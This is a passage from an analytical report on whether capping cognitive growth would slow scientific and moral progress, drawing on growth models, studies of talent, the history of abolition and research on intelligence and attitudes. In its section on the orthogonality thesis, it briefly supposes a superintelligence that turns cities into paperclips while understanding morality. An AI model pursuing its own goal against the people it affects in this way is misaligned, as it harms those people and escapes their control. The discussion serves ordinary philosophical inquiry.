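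Bloom and colleagues count each idea as a proportional improvement, so the number of ideas corresponds to the logarithm of *A*, which is (1/β) ln(1 + βgt). The slowing curve from the start of the report has the same formula, with different numbers.

The number of researchers enters the formula through *g*. If λ = 1, a workforce a thousand times larger makes initial growth a thousand times faster, and knowledge rises about 84-fold in 10,000 years instead of 8.4-fold. Adding people then has the same effect as adding time, because only the total number of researcher-years matters. Ten trillion researcher-years, the total for the billion capped researchers described earlier, would raise knowledge about 41-fold.

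These results are sensitive to β, which economists have estimated from less than a century of data. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) notes that if λ is 3/4, the same data imply a β of about 2. Knowledge would then rise 20-fold in 10,000 years with a constant workforce, and about 267-fold with a workforce a thousand times larger.

*A* is also a measure of economic productivity. A new treatment or a better engine raises it, but a proof about prime numbers may not, and a convincing answer to the problem of free will almost certainly would not. The equation is therefore most useful as evidence about technology and is only an analogy for philosophy or pure mathematics.

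### Growing and shrinking workforces

Growth in knowledge need not slow if research effort keeps rising. Suppose the workforce grows by 3 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, knowledge eventually grows by 1 per cent a year. After 1,000 years it is about 28,000 times its starting level, compared with 3.9 times for a constant workforce. But by then the society needs ten trillion times as many researchers as it began with. Even digital researchers need hardware and energy, so this growth has to end.

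Charles Jones asks whether raising researchers' ability could substitute for adding more researchers. In the equation, 3 per cent annual growth in ability has the same effect as 3 per cent annual growth in the number of researchers. He doubts that education could sustain such growth. If each year of schooling makes someone 5 per cent more productive, twenty years make her about 2.7 times as productive, but the next generation will get the same twenty years and be no more productive than she is.

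A society that brought everyone up to the ceiling would be in a similar position, since the large improvement would happen only once. Without a ceiling, people might keep improving their minds and so sustain faster growth, though nobody knows whether they could do this for long. Opponents of the ceiling can reasonably say that it removes one of the two ways to keep research effort growing. Supporters can reply that the number of researchers can still grow, and that improvements to minds probably have physical limits too.

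The capped society also has to keep its population from shrinking. Jones shows that if the population falls at a steady rate, knowledge levels off. If β = 3, λ = 1, knowledge initially grows by 1 per cent a year and the population declines by 1 per cent a year, knowledge never rises more than about 60 per cent above its starting level. Further discoveries would still be within reach, and people could resume making them if their numbers recovered, so this would not be a freeze. Jones considers it a realistic danger for ordinary humans, since women in many rich countries have fewer than two children on average. Digital persons who can live indefinitely and copy themselves could easily avoid it.

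### Adding a maximum

The growth equation assumes that people can always discover something more. Removing that assumption takes one extra factor. Let *M* be the highest level of knowledge that minds of a given ability can reach, however many of them there are:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ (1 − A/M)

While knowledge is far below *M*, the new factor is close to 1, so it makes little difference. As knowledge approaches *M*, the factor falls toward zero, and so does the rate of progress. The table shows knowledge as a multiple of its starting level, with β = 3, initial growth of about 2 per cent a year for the ordinary workforce, and an invented maximum of ten times the starting level.

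| Years | Constant workforce, no maximum | Constant workforce, maximum of 10 | Thousandfold workforce, no maximum | Thousandfold workforce, maximum of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 18.2 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 39.1 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 84.3 | 10.0 |

With a maximum, the society freezes. A thousand times as many researchers only get it there sooner.

For the ordinary workforce, the two versions differ by only about 4 per cent after a century, so nobody could tell them apart from early records, as with the slowing and levelling curves. The growth equation cannot settle whether a ceiling would cause a freeze, because it assumes there is no maximum, as Henrich's model of cultural learning did. If an economist adds a maximum, the freeze that results follows from that assumption.

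The equation is more useful for working out how much a ceiling would slow progress if it did not freeze it. Suppose uncapped minds would be a thousand times as productive as capped ones but could discover nothing that capped minds could not. With λ = 1, raising θ a thousandfold has the same effect as employing a thousand times as many researchers. The uncapped society would eventually have about ten times as much knowledge, and the capped society would take until year 100,000 to discover what the uncapped one had discovered by year 100. That delay would be enormous for someone with a fatal disease, but small compared with the billions of years a civilisation might last.

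### How much the ablest matter

Nobody can compare capped minds with enhanced ones, so the closest evidence comes from differences among people. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) followed the careers of people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the maximum score is 42 points. Each additional point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. At that rate, ten extra points are associated with about 29 per cent more publications and 55 per cent more citations.

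Everyone at the Olympiad is exceptionally good at mathematics, so the result shows that differences in ability still matter near the top. The gaps are largest for the most celebrated work. Agarwal and Gaulé calculate that an Olympiad gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department.

A high score might also help a career directly, by giving a teenager confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaulé could not test this for scores, but they could for medals, which depend on fixed cut-offs. Someone who just misses a gold medal is about as good as someone who just wins one, so a difference in their later careers would suggest that the medal itself helped. In an earlier draft, Agarwal and Gaulé concluded that talent explained the correlation better than early success did.

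But talented people also need support. Competitors from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than equally talented competitors from rich countries. If the correlation between scores and research output holds across the whole range, this gap is as large as the one associated with a difference of 16 to 19 Olympiad points. A society with a ceiling on cognitive growth could gain a great deal by giving everyone good teachers and time for research, before anyone came near the limit of human ability.

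The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, has followed about 5,000 people selected as children, many of them because they did well at around 13 on a test designed for university applicants. Of those who scored at the level of the top one in 10,000, 44 per cent had doctorates by their late thirties, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults.

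David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who now run the study, found that even within the most able 1 per cent, people in the highest quarter went on to publish more and obtain more patents than those in the lowest quarter. Ability also predicted scientific publications and patents among people with similar degrees. Lubinski and Benbow found no threshold of the kind some psychologists had suggested, above which ability stops mattering and creativity and hard work decide who succeeds.

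Early tests still miss some very good scientists. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected over a thousand Californian children with high IQs for a similar study. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he had tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each won one in physics. And participants in Stanley's study had access to special courses, so some of their success may have come from extra teaching.

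### From humans to minds beyond them

Opponents of a ceiling could argue that if a few points on a school-age test predict so much, a mind far beyond the human range should achieve enormously more. This argument has some merit. Healthy human brains have much the same design and roughly the same size, and the differences between them are small compared with the differences engineers might one day create. Neither study suggests that the benefits of ability level off near the top of the human range.

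But the figures probably exaggerate how much society would lose without its ablest members, because credit in science goes mostly to whoever makes a discovery first. If one mathematician proves a theorem in March and another would have proved it in June, the first gets nearly all the credit and citations, but without her the world would have waited only three months longer. Similarly, Wallace would have published natural selection without Darwin. Agarwal and Gaulé wrote in an early version of their paper that exceptionally talented people have an "irreplaceable ability" to create ideas. Their data show that such people produce more, but not that nobody else would have produced the same things.

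The relationship is also impossible to extend with any confidence beyond the maximum Olympiad score of 42. At 4.5 per cent per point, a mind 100 points better than a perfect score would earn about 80 times as many citations, but a calculation that is reasonable between 20 and 30 points is unreliable at 142. The benefits might grow much faster than that, or almost disappear once a mind could solve everything the available data allowed.

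All of this evidence is about the rate of discovery. Olympiad medallists prove more theorems than their colleagues, but their colleagues can usually follow the proofs and sometimes improve them. The best mathematicians rarely produce true results that no other expert could ever understand. If they regularly did, that would be some evidence that differences in human ability limit what people can understand at all. The comparison between people therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a ceiling would slow science than to the claim that it would freeze it.

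### Experiments, data and adoption

Greater intelligence would speed science up less if researchers spend most of their time waiting for something else. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project would achieve if the people working on it were smarter. Economists similarly ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or acre.

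He lists several things that can hold a project back even when intelligence is plentiful. Biological experiments take time because cells and animals can grow only so fast. Data may be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have proposed many ingenious theories but have too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and it is not clear that a superintelligence would do much better until someone built a larger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only a little further ahead. Laws and customs also slow projects down, and the laws of physics make some things impossible.

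If thinking takes up half the time a discovery requires and experiments take up the other half, infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of discovery. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time, infinitely fast thinking would make discovery ten times as fast.

Amodei nonetheless predicts that AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By the calculation above, a speedup that large would require thinking to take up about nine-tenths of the time spent on discoveries, which seems unlikely in biology. Amodei answers that better thinking also reduces waiting. A smarter biologist might design one experiment that replaces ten, or find a way to test a drug on cells in a dish instead of on patients over several years.

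He supports this with the history of biology. A small number of discoveries account for much of its progress, and the same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Many discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realised the system could edit genes.

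The CRISPR example can support either side. Smarter biologists might have had the idea in 1990, but so might a thousand times as many ordinary biologists, since ordinary biologists did eventually have it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical that intelligence limits progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a technology from its adoption, and argue that adoption is slow because people and organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many predictions to remain uncertain no matter how able the forecaster is, because the information that would settle them does not exist in advance.

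Their essay *Could AI Slow Science?*, also from 2025, applies similar reasoning to research. The number of scientific papers has grown enormously, but by several measures progress has not sped up. If the obstacle is that scientists cannot absorb or properly test what others publish, producing papers faster would not help, just as adding lanes to a road does not help traffic waiting at a tollbooth. It could even do harm. Ancient astronomers who believed the Sun went round the Earth kept their theory going by adding circles to it, and a powerful tool for fitting those circles might have delayed the discovery that the theory was wrong.

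If experiments, data and adoption are the main limits on science, a ceiling on cognitive growth would slow it much less than Bostrom fears. But adding more researchers under the ceiling would also help much less than its supporters hope, since even a billion people cannot make a thirty-year study of ageing finish sooner. Long lives would help more than large numbers, because someone who lives indefinitely can wait for the results. The ceiling would slow abstract subjects such as mathematics the most. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, which may partly explain why AI systems have recently advanced so quickly in their field.

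Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is weaker when applied to reach, because slow adoption delays the benefits of a discovery but does not stop anyone from making it. A lack of data can limit reach if the only evidence that could settle a question has disappeared or is too far away to observe, but uncapped minds would face the same limit.

### A century of progress in a decade

AI may supply large numbers of researchers much sooner than the thousand-year calculations suggest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimated that the research effort AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because computing hardware was increasing and being used more efficiently. Human research effort grows by only about 4 per cent a year. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, they expect total research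 effort to rise so fast that a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

The growth equation can be used to check whether this is enough to overcome falling research productivity. A century of growth at 2 per cent a year raises knowledge about 7.4-fold. To achieve the same increase in ten years, knowledge has to grow by 20 per cent a year, which at first takes ten times as much research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3, effort then has to grow by about 82 per cent a year as ideas get harder to find, reaching about 4,000 times today's level by the end of the decade. If AI research effort started equal to that of all human researchers together and grew 25-fold a year, it would pass that level in less than three years.

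So falling research productivity alone would not prevent a century of progress in a decade, if the trend continued for that long. But the equation assumes that experiments and factories keep pace with the researchers, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical bottlenecks would slow progress but still think a century's worth in a decade is more likely than not.

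A ceiling on intelligence would not necessarily prevent rapid progress. Much of the projected growth comes from running more AI systems and running them more efficiently, which the ceiling allows. If it permits systems about as able as the best human researchers, a capped society could have billions of them. That society would give up any extra progress from making each system smarter, and it would have to cope with a century's worth of new weapons and other dangers in ten years, with no one smarter than the best human researchers.

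Growth of 25-fold a year cannot last, because the society will run short of chips, energy or space. If its research effort stopped growing at the end of the decade, at 4,000 times today's level, knowledge would about double in the following ten years and rise about fourfold in the following century. After that, knowledge would follow the same slowing curve as before, and the equation would still not show whether the curve had a maximum.

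## How much moral progress depends on intelligence

Economists can put chip density and crop yields into a growth equation, but nobody has a comparable measure of moral progress. Ethics may also improve for different reasons than technology does. Ancient Athens had outstanding philosophers, dramatists and architects but still kept slaves. How much a ceiling would hold back moral progress depends on what ethics is about and on what has stopped people from behaving better in the past.

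### What a smarter mind could contribute

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral claim true, if anything does. Moral realists think that moral truths are independent of what anyone believes, as mathematical truths seem to be. If they are right, a smarter mind might discover moral truths as a better mathematician discovers theorems, and a ceiling on cognitive growth could put some of those truths out of reach. But a truth can be independent of what people believe and still be easy to grasp, as when small children understand that it is wrong to hurt someone for fun. A realist who opposes a ceiling for this reason therefore also has to claim that some important moral truths are too complicated for minds limited by it.

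Other philosophers think that values come from people's own attitudes, as in the David Lewis theory that Bostrom relies on. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* uses "idealized values" to mean what someone would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. Intelligence would help her work out what her attitudes imply, so a ceiling on it would limit how close she could come to that ideal.

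A third account treats morality as a set of rules that help groups cooperate. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that tribes whose members agreed not to kill one another survived, while tribes without such rules died out. Much later, philosophers tried to fit general theories to the rules. If this account is right, the theories all have serious problems because they roughly summarize a messy process, and there may be no perfect theory for a smarter mind to find. Intelligence would still help people design better rules and foresee their effects.

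Cooperation also depends on things that the ceiling leaves alone. In a standard model, two people meet repeatedly. Each gains 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 5. A cheated partner never cooperates again. If δ is the probability that they will meet again after each meeting, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 1/2.

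People who live indefinitely in the same society would easily meet this condition, and they need not be exceptionally clever to do so.

In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist. He thought humans should treat them gently but would not owe them justice. Enhanced minds might regard everyone else this way. On the cooperative account, a ceiling could therefore protect morality by keeping people similar enough in power to need one another. A realist would object that adults owe infants justice even though infants have no power.

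### Ability without good intentions

Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It could predict exactly how much people would suffer as it turned their cities into paperclips, and understand every moral theory better than any philosopher, without wanting to stop.

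The thesis is compatible with moral realism, because an agent could know what is right and not care. Even if minds above the ceiling discovered more moral truths, they might not act on them.

But the thesis only concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is. An enhanced human would start with affection, shame and a moral upbringing. Greater intelligence would probably help her to be good if she wanted to be, but it would also help her to get revenge if she wanted that.

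Another commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that the thesis has a limit, because a mind with badly incoherent values might eventually have to correct them, stop reflecting or collapse. Only some values would then be compatible with unlimited intellectual growth. This would exclude some bad values, but coherence is a weak test of goodness. The paperclip maker has only one goal, so its goals never conflict, and a tyrant who cares only about himself has fewer conflicts to resolve than a parent who also cares about strangers.

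### Whether smarter people would agree

If smarter people would all arrive at the same moral views, that would be some reason to think a capped society was missing something definite. But a commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks that people who gain IQ points, learn more facts and think harder will not necessarily converge, because reflection depends on where someone starts and the order in which she learns things. For example, someone who begins by learning facts has to choose between world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy, and whatever she reads first will affect how she understands the rest.

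Suppose an argument for eating meat and an argument against it are equally strong, worth 2 points each. A person gives full weight to the first argument she hears but halves the weight of any argument that conflicts with her current view. If she hears the argument for eating meat first, she ends up 1 point in favour (2 − 1). If she hears the same two arguments in the opposite order, she ends up 1 point against.

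Greater intelligence might fix this fault. Someone who remembered both arguments perfectly could weigh them equally, so their order wouldn't matter. The commenter doubts that even a perfect memory and a billion IQ points would solve the whole problem, because nobody has explained what it means to give every idea a fair chance. Two people with different standards of fairness could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree forever, though their intelligence would help them find exactly where they differed.

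The commenter also argues that the best available process of reflection can miss the truth, just as a person who spends a century factorising a number more than 600 digits long might find only the factors 2 and 7 and wrongly conclude that the rest is a single large prime. Another commenter replies that the comparison assumes moral realism. A number has the same prime factors whatever anyone does, but if values come from people's attitudes, there may be no independent answer for reflection to miss.

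Gloor thinks that people partly discover their idealized values and partly create them. He calls a person's values under-defined if she could go through the same careful reflection several times and confidently reach different conclusions. She would also have to make choices before she began. If she reflected alone, loneliness might distort her judgement, and if she had company, she might want her companions' approval. She could raise her own intelligence as she reflected, but then she would have to decide whether to trust the person she became.

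On this view, a capped society could be missing moralities better than its own, even if there is no single correct one. The first commenter, for example, expects all legitimate processes to reject slavery, though they might disagree about how libertarian a society should be.

He also thinks moral progress comes largely from ideas spreading among many people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's errors. He worries that a few very prolific AI systems with similar outputs could dominate the discussion, as copies of one person might in a digital society.

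### How slavery ended

The abolition of slavery gives some idea of how much moral progress has depended on understanding. People had good arguments against slavery long before they abolished it. Aristotle mentions critics who thought it contrary to nature. In the fourth century the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached against slave-owning itself, asking what price could buy a being made in the image of God. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, appealed to the Golden Rule to argue against slavery to their fellow Quakers. None of these arguments is hard to follow, but Britain did not abolish slavery in most of its empire until 1833, more than 1,400 years after Gregory's sermon.

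Ignorance was still part of the problem. Many Europeans believed false theories about race, and few had seen a slave ship. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from thousands of sailors. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789, and it sold widely. Such work gave readers facts and some acquaintance with the lives of slaves, without requiring them to be any cleverer than before.

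Self-interest kept some people from acting on what they understood. In 1773 the American politician Patrick Henry wrote that he owned slaves because of the "general inconvenience of living here without them". He added, "I will not, I cannot justify it." By 1860 the nearly four million enslaved people in the United States had a market value of about $3 billion, more than the country's railways and factories combined. Others used their intelligence to defend slavery. John C. Calhoun, one of the best debaters in the Senate, argued that it was "a positive good".

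Many enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong but lacked the power to end it, a point the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson emphasises in a 2014 lecture on social movements and British abolition. She argues that powerful people tend to confuse what they want with what is right, and that the people they dominate can seldom correct them safely. Moral argument alone is therefore unlikely to change the minds of the powerful, which often takes organised pressure such as petitions, boycotts and revolts.

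Opponents of the slave trade sent Parliament 519 petitions in 1792, with about 390,000 signatures, and hundreds of thousands of people refused to buy slave-grown sugar. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had begun a successful revolution in 1791. As many as 60,000 enslaved people rose up in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The West Indian planters lost many of their allies in Parliament through an electoral reform in 1832, and Parliament passed the abolition act the following year. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and nothing to the freed people.

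Anderson thinks people also learn from such conflicts. A revolt is evidence against the claim that slaves are content, and emancipation tests the prediction that freedom will lead to chaos. A slave owner who reasoned alone, however intelligent, would have had neither piece of evidence.

Technology may have caused most moral progress instead. One of Dai's commenters points out that rich people today have machines and paid services, so slavery would be much less useful to them than it was to a nobleman in 1526. If technology was the main cause, a ceiling that slowed it would slow moral progress too. But the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney invented in 1793, made slavery in the American South far more profitable. The historian Seymour Drescher has argued that the British slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, although other historians disagree.

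So a lack of understanding held back abolition mainly where people lacked information, while self-interest and power delayed it even among people who were informed. A smarter population might have seen through the racial theories sooner, or found a way to buy out the slave owners without a war. But there is little sign that abolition had to wait for an idea that humans could barely think of.

### Safety and wider moral concern

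In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation of why people sometimes extend moral concern to outsiders. *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?* (Fabiano 2020) summarises their argument and then criticises it.

According to the usual evolutionary story, early human groups competed with one another, so natural selection favoured people who were generous to their own group and hostile to others. Movements such as abolitionism seem to conflict with this. Buchanan and Powell call the widening of concern beyond one's own group the inclusivist anomaly, and propose that it happens because human morality responds to conditions. In their view, people distrust strangers when they face war, scarcity or infectious disease, but become more willing to include them when such threats are low, because cooperating with them then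 has advantages.

They add that the evolutionary origins of a moral trait do not determine how easily culture can change it now. To judge that, people need to know how moral attitudes develop in an individual, given their genes, upbringing and surroundings. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues more ambitiously that certain mechanisms and institutions together consistently push societies towards moral improvement.

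If Buchanan and Powell are right, a ceiling could promote moral progress by making people safer. Digital persons would not catch infectious diseases, and they might have little reason to fear one another as long as nobody could become vastly more capable than the rest. But the ceiling could have the opposite effect if the authorities kept people afraid of anyone who wanted to exceed it, and enhanced people might then become the new outsiders.

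Buchanan and Powell think that education and institutions are a better route to moral progress than the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu recommend. Fabiano replies that societies should pursue both. Even if culture can change a moral trait, technology might change it with less harm. He suggests that a technology that helped slavery's defenders see enslaved people as their equals could have prevented the civil war it took to end American slavery.

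He also questions Buchanan and Powell's other main example, the decline of war. He cites research suggesting that war declined because countries are on average further apart, not because they became less inclined to fight. Similarly, a prison can have little violence even though its inmates may be no more peaceful than people outside. Rare disasters also account for most deaths in war, so several quiet decades are weak evidence of a lasting trend.

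Fabiano also doubts that evolution prepared people for the cooperation that modern dangers require. Early humans who traded and found partners in other groups would have benefited from basic respect for outsiders. But nothing in their lives rewarded cooperation among billions of people to prevent a disaster that might never happen. A single hostile country with powerful weapons could undo the efforts of all the others, and spreading democracy by force is expensive and deadly. He estimates that the Iraq War cost over a trillion dollars and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

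These are good reasons not to assume that institutions will always be enough. But slavery also shows a difficulty with his proposal. Patrick Henry already knew he could not justify owning people, so a treatment that improved his understanding would have added little. A treatment that made him care more about his slaves might have worked, but owners with fortunes at stake would have had strong reason to refuse it. Abolitionists would have needed political power to make them take it, and with that much power they could have abolished slavery directly.

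Moral enhancement of this kind need not make anyone better at solving problems, so a society could permit treatments for empathy or fairness while forbidding radical increases in intelligence. If people most lack empathy and motivation, the ceiling would still allow the more important kind of enhancement.

### Intelligence and attitudes

In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary and colleagues studied a representative sample of 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, who took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about their attitudes at 30. Those who scored higher as children tended to be more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of democracy. Education accounted for part of the association, but occupational social class did not.

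In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri examined two British datasets covering 15,874 people. Lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood. They think lower intelligence leads to right-wing ideology and less contact with other groups, which in turn lead to more racism. If contact is part of the explanation, societies could reduce racism by increasing contact, without making anyone more intelligent.

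Such studies have trouble separating intelligence from family background, since clever children often have educated parents who pass on liberal views. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by comparing siblings in more than 300 biological and adoptive families. The sibling with the higher IQ tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, even after controlling for education and income.

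They also used polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Chance determines which of her parents' variants a child inherits, much as it determines assignment in a randomised experiment. Within families, higher scores for intelligence or education also predicted social liberalism and lower authoritarianism. PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* reports an important limitation that Edwards acknowledges: some of the variants may not be causes of intelligence and might influence politics by another route.

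The associations are modest. In an earlier combined analysis that Edwards and colleagues cite, intelligence had a correlation of −0.30 with authoritarianism and −0.20 with right-wing attitudes in general, so it accounted for about 9 and 4 per cent of the variation, respectively. These associations could still matter if a whole society became more intelligent. If the correlation with authoritarianism were entirely causal and held at all levels of intelligence, people three standard deviations more intelligent than today's average would on average be less authoritarian than about 82 per cent of people today. A ceiling at the human maximum would allow an improvement of that size.

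Whether it would count as moral progress is a separate question. Edwards and colleagues measured social liberalism partly by whether people agreed that marijuana should be legal, and another scale covered equality of wealth. Reasonable people disagree about both. *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?* used two British groups of more than 7,100 people each and found that more intelligent children also grew up to be more conservative about economics. Socialists are unlikely to accept this as evidence that intelligence leads people to correct views.

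Results on prejudice also depend on which groups researchers ask about. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, studied 5,914 Americans and asked about a wider variety of groups. People with lower cognitive ability were more prejudiced against groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, and against groups whose members had little choice about belonging. People with higher ability were more prejudiced against groups they saw as conservative, conventional or freely chosen. People with lower and higher ability showed about the same amount of bias overall.

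Some philosophers would say that disliking people for their race is worse than disliking them for opinions they chose, and on that view the more intelligent group's prejudices would still be less bad. But that is a moral judgement about the results, which the association with intelligence does not establish.

### A moral Flynn effect

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed a link between intelligence and moral progress across whole societies. IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and the largest gains were in abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that better abstract reasoning helped people set aside their own point of view and apply moral principles consistently, which made racism and cruelty harder to defend. He calls this a moral Flynn effect.

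Critics object that the timing of moral progress does not match the rise in IQ. Several European countries restricted judicial torture in the eighteenth century, and Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, long before anyone measured an increase in IQ. Scores were already rising during the two world wars. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Pinker can reply that he attributes the earlier reforms partly to the spread of reading, and that a general tendency can have terrible exceptions.

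In Norway, where the army tests the intelligence of nearly all young men, scores fell among those born after the mid-1970s. The country still legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. Moral attitudes can evidently keep changing when average scores do not rise, although older, higher-scoring Norwegians may have led this change.

If Pinker is right, that is still fairly encouraging for a capped society. Genetic change is an unlikely cause of the rise in scores, so much of the rise must have come from better schooling and habits of thought, which a society could extend to everyone without creating minds beyond the human range.

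### Reasoning for one's own side

Greater ability may do less for moral judgement if people use it to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw figures about a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
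| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 per cent improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not use it. Many people still conclude that the cream works, because they notice that 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the figures reversed, so that the cream appeared to help.

A third and fourth group saw the same numbers, this time presented as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. These participants did worse when the right answer conflicted with their politics. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but on gun control the gap between left and right was widest among them. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people had checked the arithmetic mainly when they disliked the obvious answer.

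That conclusion now looks doubtful. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand repeated the test with a large representative sample of Americans and five political topics. People again did better when the figures supported their own side, but those who were good with numbers were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. Contrary to what Kahan and colleagues feared, numerical ability probably does not make this bias worse, though it does not remove it.

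Professional ethicists provide another test. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors and reported in 2014 that 60 per cent of ethicists considered it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly. Only 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy agreed. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at the previous evening's meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance. The ethicists did not behave noticeably better in most other ways either, such as voting or answering students' emails.

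In 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a similar study of 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved much like the other professors, except that they disapproved more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it. In another study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had some students read and discuss an argument against eating meat. Meat then fell from 52 to 45 per cent of those students' campus food purchases, while its share stayed the same in a comparison group. Moral argument can evidently change people's behaviour a little without changing their intelligence.

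Reflection is a different trait from intelligence, though tests of the two overlap. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* (Byrd, 2021) reviews research on people's willingness to stop and reconsider their first answer. In a typical test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

People who do well on these questions are more likely to be atheists or agnostics, to be politically liberal in some countries, and to judge moral dilemmas by their consequences. These results are hard to interpret. For example, other studies found that reflective people were also more likely to follow moral rules. Several of the associations did not replicate. Experiments that tried to make people more reflective changed their philosophical judgements little, and sometimes in the opposite direction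 from what the earlier studies suggested.

Byrd also reports that reflection is associated with particular beliefs, such as views about God, among people with doctorates in philosophy. But someone who catches the mistake in the bat-and-ball problem is not necessarily right about God. Most evidence that reflection improves judgement comes from questions with known answers, such as whether a news story is false. Researchers have no such answers in philosophy, so they can't check whether the more reflective participants are right more often.

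### Moral questions that turn on facts

All this evidence comes from people within the human range of intelligence and from moral mistakes that humans managed to correct. If some moral errors were too hard for humans to notice, people would still be making them, and they would be missing from any history of moral progress. Abolition is therefore better evidence about mistakes that capped minds can recognise than about those they cannot.

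Greater intelligence would not obviously resolve some current moral disputes, such as the one over eating meat. Farmers kill over 80 billion land animals a year for food, and hardly anyone doubts that pigs can suffer. The study of ethicists suggests that many people who object to the killing still eat meat.

Some moral progress may require knowledge that nobody has. Michael Dickens argues in *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) that discovering facts could eventually settle almost all moral disagreements. He accepts that facts alone cannot fully determine what people ought to do, but he thinks most disputes that look like conflicts of basic values are really about facts, including some that are very hard to discover. If he is right, limiting what a society can learn in science and philosophy would also limit its moral progress.

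His first example is consciousness. Nobody knows how to compare the intensity of two people's experiences, let alone a person's and an insect's. There may be about ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that insects can suffer and, if they can, each one's suffering matters a thousandth as much as a human's. Multiplying these figures would give insects as much weight as 100 trillion humans, but if insects feel nothing, the right weight is zero. People can make decisions under such uncertainty, but those decisions might be terrible.

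If Colin McGinn is right that humans cannot understand how brains produce experience, a ceiling at the human maximum might leave this question open forever. Digital persons would at least have a new way to investigate it, because they could alter parts of their own minds and report what changed. A sceptic would answer that a program with no experiences could produce the same reports.

A society of digital persons would also need to know how to count copies. Dickens asks whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one, or the same amount. If ten billion identical copies live the same happy day, the society has produced either ten billion happy days or one. Miscounting could matter more than almost anything else its government did. Dickens thinks the question has a factual answer but has no idea how anyone would find it.

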